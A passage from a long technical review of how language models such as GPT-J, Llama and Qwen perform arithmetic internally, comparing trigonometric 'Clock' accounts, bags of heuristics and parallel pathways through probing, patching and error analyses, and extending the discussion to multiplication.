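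By contrast, Feucht and colleagues didn't need to enlarge anything when they copied the sum along the sixteen directions found by distributed alignment search, so a small set of directions is enough to control the answer at this layer. These directions overlap substantially with the circles that the probes found, but they evidently include something that the probes miss. The comparison slightly favours the sixteen directions, because the researchers trained them to change the answer and trained the probes only to read the sum.

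### Training a model toward perfect circles

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when Llama's circles become more regular. They used 1,074 questions about months, with offsets as large as 95, and Llama 3.1-8B answered 36.3% correctly. They then added a small set of weights to the model and, without training on the correct answers, trained these weights to move its representations of the starting month and the offset toward ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20.

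Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% that the researchers achieved by training on the answers. Training on the answers had also made the circles more regular, even though the researchers did not train for this. Both results suggest the circles are connected to the calculation.

But the improved circles didn't account for the gain in accuracy. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying the same number of random directions had just as little effect. Copying the sixteen directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain, so the training must have changed something besides the circles it targeted.

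The circles may matter even though the transfer failed, because Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert a sum such as 30 into a month. Feucht and colleagues examined month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, such as the one about twenty months after October. When they copied the model's internal sum into an addition prompt, the sum was correct in 63% of cases. Cleaner circles for the operands would do little to fix the conversion. The extra training may have improved that step through changes outside the circles.

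*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) cites a finding by Štefánik and colleagues that arithmetic accuracy can be predicted from how closely the representation of the answer follows ideal waves. This correlation would be expected if the model relied on the waves, but it could also arise because difficult problems disturb both the waves and the answer, without one causing the other.

### The missing step

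None of this evidence shows how a model turns two operands into a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they "do not know the exact mechanism" by which GPT-J does this. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation.

They defend their account by arguing that computing the helix of the sum is the crux of the Clock algorithm. Since that helix has a causal role in all the models they studied, they consider the evidence "compelling". The argument has some force because, in GPT-J, most of the helix's early effect passes through later layers, so it can't just reflect the periodic pattern in the number tokens the model is about to produce.

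Still, a model could build the same helix without using any trigonometric identity. It could find the answer's position on the short circles with a lookup table. For 36 + 59, a table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 could write a vector that points to 5 on the circle with period 10. The model could find the position on the long circles by adding sizes along the straight line. That method's typical error in GPT-J is about 2.2, according to the rough calculation earlier. On a circle with period 100, this is only 8 degrees, which is accurate enough for a rough position. On a circle with period 10, it is 79 degrees, or more than two digits, which is too large an error for the method to work.

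A model that combined these two methods would represent the sum as a helix, and patching that helix would change its answer exactly as the trigonometric account predicts. But its method would be closer to the parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku than to the Clock algorithm. The helix shows only the format of the result, which several methods can produce.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the circuit in Llama 3.1-8B as "a truly general and reliable algorithm". Even if that is correct, it doesn't establish how the circuit adds, because a complete lookup table for the last digits would be just as general and reliable for that part of the sum.

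### Do Llama's neurons supply the step?

The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama can in principle do the required multiplication, since each one multiplies a gate value by an up value. A product of two cosines gives half the wave for the sum plus half an unwanted wave in the difference $a-b$, but a product of two sines can remove the unwanted part:

$$-\sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a+b)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a-b))$$

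Adding this to the product of cosines cancels the waves in $a-b$ and leaves $\cos(w(a+b))$.

The nonlinear function SiLU, which Llama applies to the gate value, is no obstacle either. For any value $x$,

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-x) = x$$

Two neurons with opposite gate weights and opposite output vectors can compute an exact product. With this method, the trigonometric identities need four products, or eight neurons, for each circle. The circle for period 2 needs only one product, or two neurons, because its sine is always zero. Six circles, including that one, would take 42 neurons, more than the 28 that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18. A less exact version could use fewer.

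The measurements don't show whether Llama uses such a scheme. Feucht and colleagues found only mixed neurons in ordinary addition, so none of the 28 simply multiplies a wave in one operand by a wave in the other.

Mixed neurons can still contribute to the multiplication. If the gate and up values both contain $x+y$, with $x=\cos(wa)$ and $y=\cos(wb)$, their product is

$$(x+y)^2 = x^2 + y^2 + 2xy$$

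The last term is the product that the identity requires, but other neurons would have to cancel the first two. Showing that the model adds angles would require measuring these unwanted terms and checking that they cancel. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons' combined output points roughly to the right place on each circle. This is weaker evidence, because a lookup table could produce the same output.

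A table and a formula are especially hard to tell apart when the period is short. With period 5, there are only 25 combinations of remainders, so a few neurons could cover them using either one. With period 100, there are 10,000 combinations, far too many for a few neurons to store as a table. Those neurons must respond smoothly to the operands, but they could do so by estimating the size of the sum, without multiplying sines and cosines.

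### Multiplication without a multiplying neuron

GPT-J's neurons have no separate gate, so no single neuron can multiply two waves directly. A proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that a whole layer of such neurons can nevertheless add angles. It concerns a network of ReLU neurons, each of which adds one wave for each operand:

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos(wa+\phi_1) + \cos(wb+\phi_2)\right)$$

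Each neuron has its own random phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and adds to the score of each candidate answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(wc+\phi_1+\phi_2)$. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives the correct sum modulo an odd prime approaches 1.

This works because ReLU bends the combined wave, which creates a small component that depends on $a+b$. Averaging over all the phases removes everything else. One can calculate the remaining average vote as

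$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c)) \approx 0.135\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is a smaller version of the Clock's score. If GPT-J adds in a similar way, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not have found the identity in any single neuron, because only the neurons' total follows it. Their failure to isolate the step is therefore weak evidence against angle addition. But the proof is about a network with hand-chosen weights, so it shows only that the method is possible.

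*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) looked for the product terms directly in an image generator trained to take pictures that stand for $a$ and $b$ and produce the picture for their sum. The attention layer contained the separate sines and cosines of the operands, and the input to the next layer's nonlinear function already contained their products. One factor of each product came from the information that attention copied, and the other from the attention weights.

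That route is probably not available to these language models. Nikankin and colleagues found that the heads in Llama 3-8B deliver each operand separately, so the MLPs must combine them. The same kind of test on a language model's MLPs would have to distinguish products of waves from other functions of the operands, such as entries in a lookup table.

Removing neurons one at a time could also help. If a neuron is a table entry for 6 and 9, removing it should mainly affect sums of numbers ending in those digits. If it supplies one product in a trigonometric identity, removing it should affect many combinations of digits and leave errors that depend on the difference between the operands, because the unwanted wave in $a-b$ would no longer cancel. This test could also show whether neuron 1712, which treats two even numbers differently from two odd ones, is typical of Llama's addition neurons.

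## What mistakes and reuse say about whether this is an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues titled their paper "Arithmetic Without Algorithms", while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that language models learn to implement complex mathematical algorithms. Both teams studied GPT-J, which gets about a fifth of two-digit additions wrong. They disagree partly because they use the word "algorithm" differently.

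### Two meanings of the word

Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a single, cohesive procedure that works for every problem of its kind, like the column addition that children learn. A collection of unrelated rules that usually gives the right answer doesn't qualify.

Kantamneni and Tegmark use a weaker standard for what counts as an algorithm. They want to know how a model represents the relevant quantities and how later components manipulate them. Under this standard, GPT-J has an algorithm if it turns representations of $a$ and $b$ into a representation of $a+b$ by a rule that one can write down, even if the process often goes wrong. They assume that GPT-J has one and ask why it still makes mistakes.

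The strict meaning is hard to apply. A child who knows column addition and occasionally slips is still using column addition. Few people would call a list of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 an algorithm for adding, even though every entry is correct. A procedure differs from a list because it produces many answers from few parts. Some of those parts can be memorised facts. Column addition requires a child to know the 100 sums of two single digits by heart, so a neuron that looks like a memorised rule could still be part of an algorithm.

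The order of steps doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Yan found that different kinds of information become readable in a consistent order across Llama's layers. A bag of heuristics would also produce some order, because its indirect heuristics supply information that later neurons use.

### Adding with remainders

Goodfire compares Llama's addition neurons to a residue number system, which shows how one mechanism can fit both descriptions. Suppose we represent each number by its remainders after division by 4, 5 and 11. To add 47 and 85, we add the remainders separately and remove complete multiples of the divisor:

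| Divisor | Remainder of 47 | Remainder of 85 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The only number from 0 to 219 with the remainders 0, 2 and 0 is 132, which is the correct sum. We can work through the rows in any order, and no carry passes between them. Someone who had memorised an addition table for each divisor, with 16, 25 and 121 entries, could add any two numbers from 0 to 109. Those 162 entries cover 12,100 problems. The method is an algorithm because it is general and exact within its range.

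An algorithm can also take the form of a bag of heuristics. A model could have one neuron for each possible remainder when the result is divided by 4, 5 or 11, which makes 4 + 5 + 11 = 20 neurons. Each neuron that detects its remainder gives one vote to every number with that remainder. For 47 + 85, the number 132 gets three votes, and every other number from 0 to 219 gets at most two. All three divisors are on the list that Nikankin and colleagues used, so they could classify every one of these neurons as a modulo heuristic. But adding the votes in any order gives the right answer for every result in this range, provided that the neurons detect the remainders correctly.

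In this example, the individual rules are heuristics, and together they form an algorithm. A bag of heuristics amounts to an algorithm if its rules cover every case and always combine to produce the right answer. Whether this describes a real model depends on how close its rules come to meeting those conditions.

Llama's mechanism only loosely resembles a residue number system. Its periods all divide 100, so the model could get the last two digits from the period-100 circle alone if it could read that circle precisely enough. The shorter periods add precision but no new information.

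In the example with 20 neurons, if the neurons for division by 11 stopped working, 132 would tie with 112, 152 and every other number that differs from it by a multiple of 20. We could tell from the errors which remainders the system still computed correctly.

### GPT-J is usually wrong by 10

When GPT-J gets an addition wrong, slightly more than half of its answers are numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of these numbers are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high.

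They first suspected a problem with carrying. Forgetting to carry the 1 in 47 + 38 gives 75 instead of 85. But 42 + 31 has nothing to carry, so a forgotten carry can't explain an answer of 63 instead of 73. If carrying were the problem, answers that are 10 too low should come mainly from problems whose last digits add up to 10 or more. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two properties occur together more often than chance would explain, found no significant connection. By the paper's figures, at least 440 answers were 10 too low, so a strong connection would probably have shown up.

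The researchers then studied how GPT-J converts the helix of the sum into logits. They selected the 693 neurons that account for 80% of the direct effect on the answer and used the logit lens to find which numbers each one promotes. Most promote and suppress numbers in a repeating pattern, often with the same period as the strongest wave in the neuron's input. The most common dominant period in the model's final logits is 10, so when the right answer is 85, GPT-J also gives high logits to 75 and 95.

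This doesn't explain why low answers are more common than high ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the logits for each problem and found that it almost always slopes downward, which favours smaller numbers. They think this preference also explains why GPT-J makes most of its mistakes on large operands. One could test whether the slope causes the low answers by removing it from the logits and checking whether low and high errors become equally common.

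All three accounts of addition predict errors of 10. In the readout of 36 + 59, for example, the trigonometric account's circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 can't separate 75, 85 and 95, so only the period-100 circle and the straight line can distinguish them. On the heuristics account, neurons for sums ending in 5 support all three numbers equally, so the answer depends on the neurons for ranges. On the parallel account, an error of 10 occurs when the last digit is right but the estimate of the sum's size is off by more than 5. None of these methods needs a separate carrying step, so the failed test isn't evidence against any of them.

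The errors are evidence against two simpler methods. If GPT-J used column addition, forgotten carries would be the most natural source of answers that are 10 too low. If it added positions along a line, most wrong answers should be off by only 1 or 2.

### Llama fails despite having enough heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama 3-8B's neurons to find the cause of its mistakes, comparing 50 problems it solved with 50 it got wrong. They considered two explanations. The model might have too few heuristic neurons that match some problems. Or the matching neurons might be ineffective, either because they stay inactive when they should be active or because their output vectors do little to promote the correct answer.

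To test whether the model failed because it had too few heuristics, the researchers counted the heuristic neurons that matched each problem. Failed problems had more of them on average than solved ones, so a shortage was not the cause. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by the logit its output vector gives to the correct answer, and summed the results. This total was slightly higher for solved problems. They concluded that failures come mainly from weak support for the correct answer.

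In the simplest heuristics account, an answer is more reliable when more rules match, but this predicts the wrong result for the count of matching rules. The version that weighs each neuron's contribution predicts the right result for the total contribution, but so do the other accounts. If the late MLPs produce the answer's logit, we would expect it to be lower when the model fails, whatever method they use. A trigonometric readout with a slightly misplaced angle, for example, would also lower it.

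The comparison also omits support for competing answers. A model answers incorrectly when another number gets a higher logit, which can happen even if the correct answer has plenty of support. Measuring how much the same neurons contribute to the model's wrong answer would be more informative. If most of that contribution came from neurons for the correct last digit, Llama's mistakes would resemble GPT-J's. The sample is also small, and Nikankin and colleagues don't specify whether it contains only one operation. If it mixes all four, some of the difference between correct and incorrect answers may come from the operations.

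### Mistakes near a threshold

If a model follows a sound procedure with imprecise numbers, its mistakes should occur where a small imprecision matters most. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen3-4B, a model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. The test used 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers.

The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to account for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet. Take 123 + 392 + 136 = 651. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5. The tens column adds up to 14, or 1.4 hundreds, and the units column adds up to 11, or 0.11 hundreds. Together, the tens and units contribute 1.51 hundreds. The whole part is the carry, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

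Wen and colleagues call the 1.51 the carry potential. If $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the column sums to the right of the current digit, starting with the nearest, the carry potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

They propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with a small random error and then rounds down. The estimate of 1.51 can be off by nearly half without changing the carry, but an estimate of 1.98 only has to be 0.02 too high for the carry to become 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$, the probability of a wrong carry is

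$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The measured error rates had the predicted shape, with peaks near whole numbers and low points halfway between them. The best fit had $\sigma \approx 0.05$ and explained 80% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.80$). With that value, the formula gives these error rates:

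| Carry potential | Correct carry | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | Practically 0 |
| 1.90 | 1 | 2% |
| 1.95 | 1 | 16% |
| 1.98 | 1 | 34% |
| 2.02 | 2 | 34% |

The researchers also trained probes to read the current column's sum and the carry from the last layer. They then used these readings to correct the model's digits, and in some runs replaced one of the readings with the true value:

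| Column sum | Carry | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| From the probe | From the probe | 86.7% |
| True value | From the probe | 90.5% |
| From the probe | True value | 96.0% |

Supplying the true carry helps much more than supplying the true column sum, so the carry is the weaker part. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the last layer's activations from one digit toward the next. Changing a digit that the model had got wrong near a threshold took a smaller push than changing a correct one. This is less convincing evidence for a noisy carry, because the last layer is about to produce the digit, and any two digits with similar logits would be easy to exchange there, whatever had made the logits similar.

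The procedure Wen and colleagues describe would give the right answer on every input if there were no noise. It is an algorithm in the looser sense, and its mistakes can be predicted from the numbers in the problem. It also resembles the parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since it combines an exact digit with an estimate of size. But heuristics could produce the same errors, because neurons that respond to ranges such as "the carry potential is between 1 and 2" would also be unreliable near the edges if their activity faded gradually. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't located the circuit, and Bolton and colleagues could not reproduce the error pattern for multiplication.

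GPT-J's mistakes probably have a different cause. In a sum of two two-digit numbers, the carry potential for the tens is the sum of the last digits divided by 10, so it falls exactly on a threshold when those digits add up to 10. With the same amount of noise as in Qwen, the formula predicts a wrong carry in about half of these cases, but in only about 2% of cases when the digits add up to 9 or 11. Nearly all answers that are 10 too low would then come from problems that require a carry, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would have detected this. An answer that is 10 too low therefore may not come from a forgotten carry, even if it looks like one.

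### The same neurons in words, code and symbols

A procedure that operates on quantities should work however the problem is worded. Nikankin and colleagues ask whether models learn "robust reusable algorithms", so reuse is a fair test by their own standard.

The neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in three Llama models pass this test at least partly, since they matter for bare expressions, word problems and Python code alike. For each format, the researchers used a fast approximation to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then patched these one at a time to rank them by their effect on the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and less as the lists grew longer, so the most important neurons are the ones that the formats are most likely to share. If the models used a separate mechanism for each format, the top of the rankings should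 have little in common.

The shared neurons also account for most of the late MLPs' contribution to arithmetic. An experiment replaced the activations of all the other neurons in those layers with their averages, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, the models' faithfulness came close to its maximum when the shared neurons came from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer.

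The repair experiment tests reuse more directly. Copying the shared neurons' activations from a format that Llama 3-8B had solved corrected over 97% of its failures on bare additions and subtractions. The experiment covered up to 600 failures for each combination of operation and formats, and changed the neurons only at the last token.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most such failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit. This fits the earlier finding that when Llama gets a problem wrong, enough heuristic neurons match the problem, but the correct answer gets slightly too little support.

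In one control, copying random neurons repaired almost nothing, but that is an easy test to pass because most neurons have little to do with the answer. In the other, the researchers copied the shared neurons from a successful run with different operands. They describe this second control in their methods, but their discussion of the results covers only the matching operands and the random neurons.

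### Does the transfer simply carry the answer across?

Copying the activations probably supplies the answer itself, at least in part. The copied neurons are in layers 16 and later, where the model forms the result and prepares its output, and most of the labels for the shared addition neurons describe the result. If a neuron is active because the result ends in 8, copying its activation gives the failed run that last digit. Copying enough of these neurons supplies the complete answer, so the failed run no longer needs to do the addition.

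The mismatched control could help settle this, but only if the researchers checked which answer the model gives. Suppose the model gets 226 − 68 wrong as a bare expression, and the copied activations come from a successful run of 90 − 40. The transfer will probably not produce 158, because the activations belong to another problem. If the model answers 50, the neurons have carried over the answer to 90 − 40. If it gives some other number, they must interact with what the failed run had already computed.

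An even better test would copy activations from a different problem with the same answer, such as 200 − 42. Stolfo and colleagues used pairs like this to separate components that carry the operands from components that carry the result. If activations from 200 − 42 repaired 226 − 68, the repair would not depend on anything specific to the original operands. If copying only the neurons with operand labels repaired the failure, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared procedure, because the model would still have to do the subtraction itself.

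Even a transfer that only supplies the answer shows that the later layers can read the answer in the same format whether the problem was written as code, words or symbols. But reusing an output format is less impressive than reusing a method of adding. Some of the shared neurons might help to write 158 whenever that number comes next, even when the model is only repeating it from the prompt. Testing the neurons on prompts that only require repeating a number would show how many of them are specific to arithmetic.

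Llama's answers about months and weekdays are better evidence that it reuses a method of addition. When Feucht and colleagues copied an ordinary sum into a question about months, the model still had to turn the number into a month, so the copied information wasn't simply the final answer.

Reuse of neurons across prompt formats weakens the idea that each kind of prompt has its own collection of memorised answers. It doesn't favour either heuristics or trigonometric algorithms, because neurons that implement heuristics can serve several formats as easily as neurons that compute waves.

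### Whether a mixture can amount to understanding

Some philosophers accept that language models do arithmetic with a mixture of mechanisms and ask whether such a mixture can count as understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding something as grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels: having a concept, connecting concepts into facts, and finding a principle that unifies many facts. A model reaches the third level, which they call principled understanding, when it implements a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs.

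Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the small network that replaced its memorised sums modulo 113 with a compact circuit for adding angles. Ordinary addition in large models is a harder case, which they describe as many heuristics working in parallel, some for remainders and some for size. They call the general pattern a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and think it can include real understanding alongside simpler shortcuts.

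The two cases may differ in how their parts are related, since the small network's neurons follow a single formula and Llama's heuristics apparently don't. Working in parallel can't be the difference, because the small network also combines several separate calculations, as Beckmann and Queloz point out.

Beckmann and Queloz also raise the main objection to crediting such mixtures with understanding. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice when a shortcut fails, override it and look for a few principles that explain many cases. This search for simple principles makes an explanation robust and gives others a reason to trust it. Language models have no comparable drive toward simplicity, and a high score doesn't show whether a model relies on a unifying mechanism or on many shallow rules. Even when a model has a sound mechanism, others may override it. For instance, researchers have found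 a circuit that correctly judges whether a syllogism is valid, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can overpower it.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, by the same two philosophers, takes a more permissive view. It compares a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. The jury can reach a well-founded verdict even if no single juror grasps the whole case. On this view, it is a mistake to expect one mechanism behind each ability, because that expectation comes from our experience with people. A model understands a task to the extent that it contains sound circuitry for the task, reliably uses that circuitry when appropriate, and bases its output on it. Circuitry can be more or less sound, and only for a particular kind of task and range of cases.

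This standard describes the mistakes sensibly. When GPT-J is wrong, it usually finds the right last digit but fails to choose between numbers 10 apart. Llama has neurons that can produce the right answer to a sum written in Python, but they sometimes have the wrong activations when the same sum is written in symbols. Neither these failures nor correct answers prove whether a model has a sound method.

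Defenders of this view can explain away any failure by suggesting that the model has sound circuitry that something else overpowered. To keep the claim testable, they have to identify the circuitry beforehand and predict where it will work. This is partly possible for addition in Llama, but researchers know far too little about the mechanisms behind most other abilities.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a less flattering description. It accepts that the internal successes of deep learning systems may be real but argues that they often form a patchwork, without a small set of rules the system can reuse everywhere. It borrows the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's distinction between organic theories, whose parts belong together, and monstrous ones, whose parts have little to do with one another. Queloz and Beckmann resist calling AI understanding "fragmented" because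 the word suggests that these systems have lost a unity they ought to have.

Whether a language model does arithmetic with an algorithm is partly an empirical question. Llama's 28 addition neurons look organized because each group handles one circle. The larger collection that Nikankin and colleagues found looks more like a patchwork, though their categories may hide some of its structure.

The objection about trust is also weaker for small numbers than for a medical diagnosis, because anyone can test a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see which ones it gets wrong. The internal mechanism matters more for untested problems, but even a sound circuit can be trusted only within the range of numbers it can represent.

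## Whether either account covers multiplication, division and longer numbers

Most of the evidence for both accounts comes from models adding two short numbers. A general account of arithmetic should also explain how the same models multiply, divide and handle numbers too long for a single token.

### Four operations in Llama

Nikankin and colleagues looked for a separate set of attention heads for each operation in Llama 3-8B:

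| Operation | Attention heads needed | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 |

Multiplication needs more than three times as many heads as addition, and its circuit explains less of the model's behaviour. Five of its 20 heads are in layers 17 to 22, counting from 0, where addition no longer needs attention. Multiplication may therefore involve more than moving the two operands to the last token and having the MLPs do the remaining computation.

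Nikankin found an average overlap of 54% between the neurons important for two operations. Baeumel and colleagues found much less overlap between addition and subtraction. Among the top 100 neurons for each digit position, the overlap was 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. But they chose neurons by their sensitivity to one digit position, and a neuron could matter for both operations but track the units in only one.

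Only division has multi-result neurons, which promote two to four unrelated answers. Division problems share the same answers unusually often. Nikankin and colleagues drop the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 gives 11. If both operands are random numbers from 1 to 300, about half of the quotients are 0, a quarter are 1 and a twelfth are 2. A neuron that promotes a few small numbers can therefore help with many problems.

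Neurons also qualify for the multi-result label more easily than for the others. For a range or remainder label, the researchers fix the rule in advance and check whether the neuron follows it. For the multi-result label, their program looks at the answers the neuron supports most and searches for a small set that covers enough of them. The label therefore summarises what the neuron does without explaining why those answers belong together.

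Later work on Llama suggests that the heuristics account extends to multiplication and division, but less neatly. Naganna and colleagues had to keep more neurons to recover the model's performance on these operations. When they copied the activations of shared neurons from a successful run into a failed one, they repaired 80% to 85% of the multiplication errors, compared with over 97% for addition and subtraction. For division, copying from word problems repaired about 90% of the errors. Copying from Python code gave less consistent results, which grew worse as they copied activations from more neurons. They suspect that the larger sets included neurons whose activity was specific to code.

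Accuracy on multiplication depends heavily on the format of the problem. Naganna and colleagues tested models on 2,520 products with answers below 1,000. Llama 3-8B got 75% of them right as bare expressions, 65% as word problems and 97% as Python code. Llama 3.2-1B got 21% right as bare expressions and 73% as code. In Llama 3-8B, only 20% of the shared multiplication neurons had exactly the same heuristic types in all three formats, although the types overlapped considerably.

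### The helix on other tasks

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J's helix on five tasks besides addition. They again replaced the vector for a number $a$ and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose at the best layer:

| Task | Complete stream | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
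| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix works very well for subtraction, achieving 95% of the effect of the complete stream. The trigonometric account predicts this, because subtracting a number means turning the other way around the circle. The helix also does best on odd and even numbers, though all the effects there are small. On the remaining tasks it does worse than the principal components, and for division by 5 it does no better than a polynomial.

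Periods missing from the fitted helix may explain some of this. The last digit of 1.5 × a repeats only when a grows by 20. For example, 1.5 × 2, 1.5 × 12 and 1.5 × 22 are 3, 18 and 33. The last digit of a ÷ 5 repeats when a grows by 50. The helix has no circle for either period, although Feucht and colleagues found both in Llama 3.1-8B. GPT-J could get the same information from the circle with period 100, but only by reading it precisely. Fitting a helix with periods 20 and 50 to the same vectors would be a simple test.

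The equation x − a = 0 is a different kind of failure because it requires no calculation. The model only has to repeat a, but the helix still achieves just 68% of the effect of the complete stream, so the vector must contain information useful for repeating a number that is missing from the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J may use additional structure for tasks other than addition.

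All five tasks combine one variable number with a constant, and the researchers changed only the vector for the variable. The results therefore concern how GPT-J represents an operand. They don't show how it multiplies or divides two numbers that both vary.

### Why adding angles does not multiply

On a circle with period 10, the number 6 is at 216 degrees and 7 is at 252 degrees. Adding the angles gives 108 degrees after removing a full turn, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 6 + 7. The last digit of 6 × 7 is 2, at 72 degrees. To get there by turning, a model would have to start at zero and turn by 216 degrees seven times. In general, the angle for a product is

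$$\frac{2\pi ab}{T} = b \times \frac{2\pi a}{T}$$

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, but to compute $a \times b$ the model has to multiply the angle of $a$ by the number $b$. The angle-addition identities can't do that in one step.

A lookup table with 100 entries is enough to find the last digit of a product, just as for addition, because that digit depends only on the last digits of the operands. A model could combine the table with an estimate of the product's size. The heuristics account and the parallel account therefore have an advantage, since neither needs a new kind of step for multiplication.

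A network can still multiply with angles if it first renumbers its inputs so that multiplication becomes addition. Logarithms do this for ordinary numbers, and a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths that represent logarithms. Modular arithmetic has an equivalent called the discrete logarithm. Modulo 7, one can write every number from 1 to 6 as a power of 3:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
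| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding their powers, which are also 2 and 4. The total, 6, wraps around to 0, and the number for 0 is 1. This is correct because 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found that a small transformer learns this method. Earlier, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use every frequency about equally, while networks trained on addition use only a few. Nguyen used nearly the same network and training as Nanda and colleagues, but the task was multiplication modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity in one frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms,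 496 neurons did, and four frequencies stood out in the embedding.

The apparent disorder came from listing the numbers in the wrong order. This also helps explain another result from the 2024 paper, in which a network trained on multiplication learned addition faster, but reusing only the embeddings from addition didn't help with multiplication. Both operations can use the same mechanism for adding angles, but each requires a different ordering of the numbers. Nguyen found sparse frequencies for ten different primes. With modulus 113, they appeared in about 80% of runs with different random starting weights. The evidence is spectra and heat maps, with no interventions to show that the network depends on these frequencies.

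This route is unlikely to help a language model much. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 begin 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, so a higher power isn't always a larger number, and ordinary products don't wrap around at a prime. Such a numbering also can't cover all ten decimal digits. The powers of 3, for example, end only in 1, 3, 9 and 7. A language model could use ordinary logarithms to estimate a product's size, but Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't include a logarithmic fit in their comparisons.

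### Learning long multiplication

Long multiplication combines many small products. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied small transformers trained from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the operands, numbered from the right starting at 0, the total for column $k$ is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

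where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth column from the right needs four products of its own and a carry that depends on six others.

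With ordinary training, a network with two layers and four heads got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete answers, and a network with 12 layers did no better. The digits ran from right to left in both the training data and the networks' answers. The small network learned the first two digits and the last one quickly and the third digit later, but it never learned the four digits between the third and the last.

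The same small network reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with the intermediate steps written out, then removed those steps a few tokens at a time. Its first attention layer learned to collect pairs of digits and store information about them at earlier tokens. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, its second attention layer retrieved the pairs needed for that column. A probe could read the column totals much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed.

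To test their diagnosis, the researchers again trained the network without showing it intermediate steps, but added a second goal: predicting each column total from the output of two attention heads. Accuracy rose to 99%. The original network was therefore large enough to multiply, but ordinary training hadn't led it to connect the distant digits.

The successful network also represented digits with waves. Six functions, a constant and waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, explained 99% of the variation in its final layer after projection onto the digit embeddings. The same functions would explain only about 56% if the ten digits had random values. But this doesn't show how the network multiplied the digits. Each head in the first layer produces a weighted sum of two digit vectors, which is not yet a product. Bai and colleagues describe their account as partial, and it leaves open whether later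 parts of the network use a table or a formula for the digit products.

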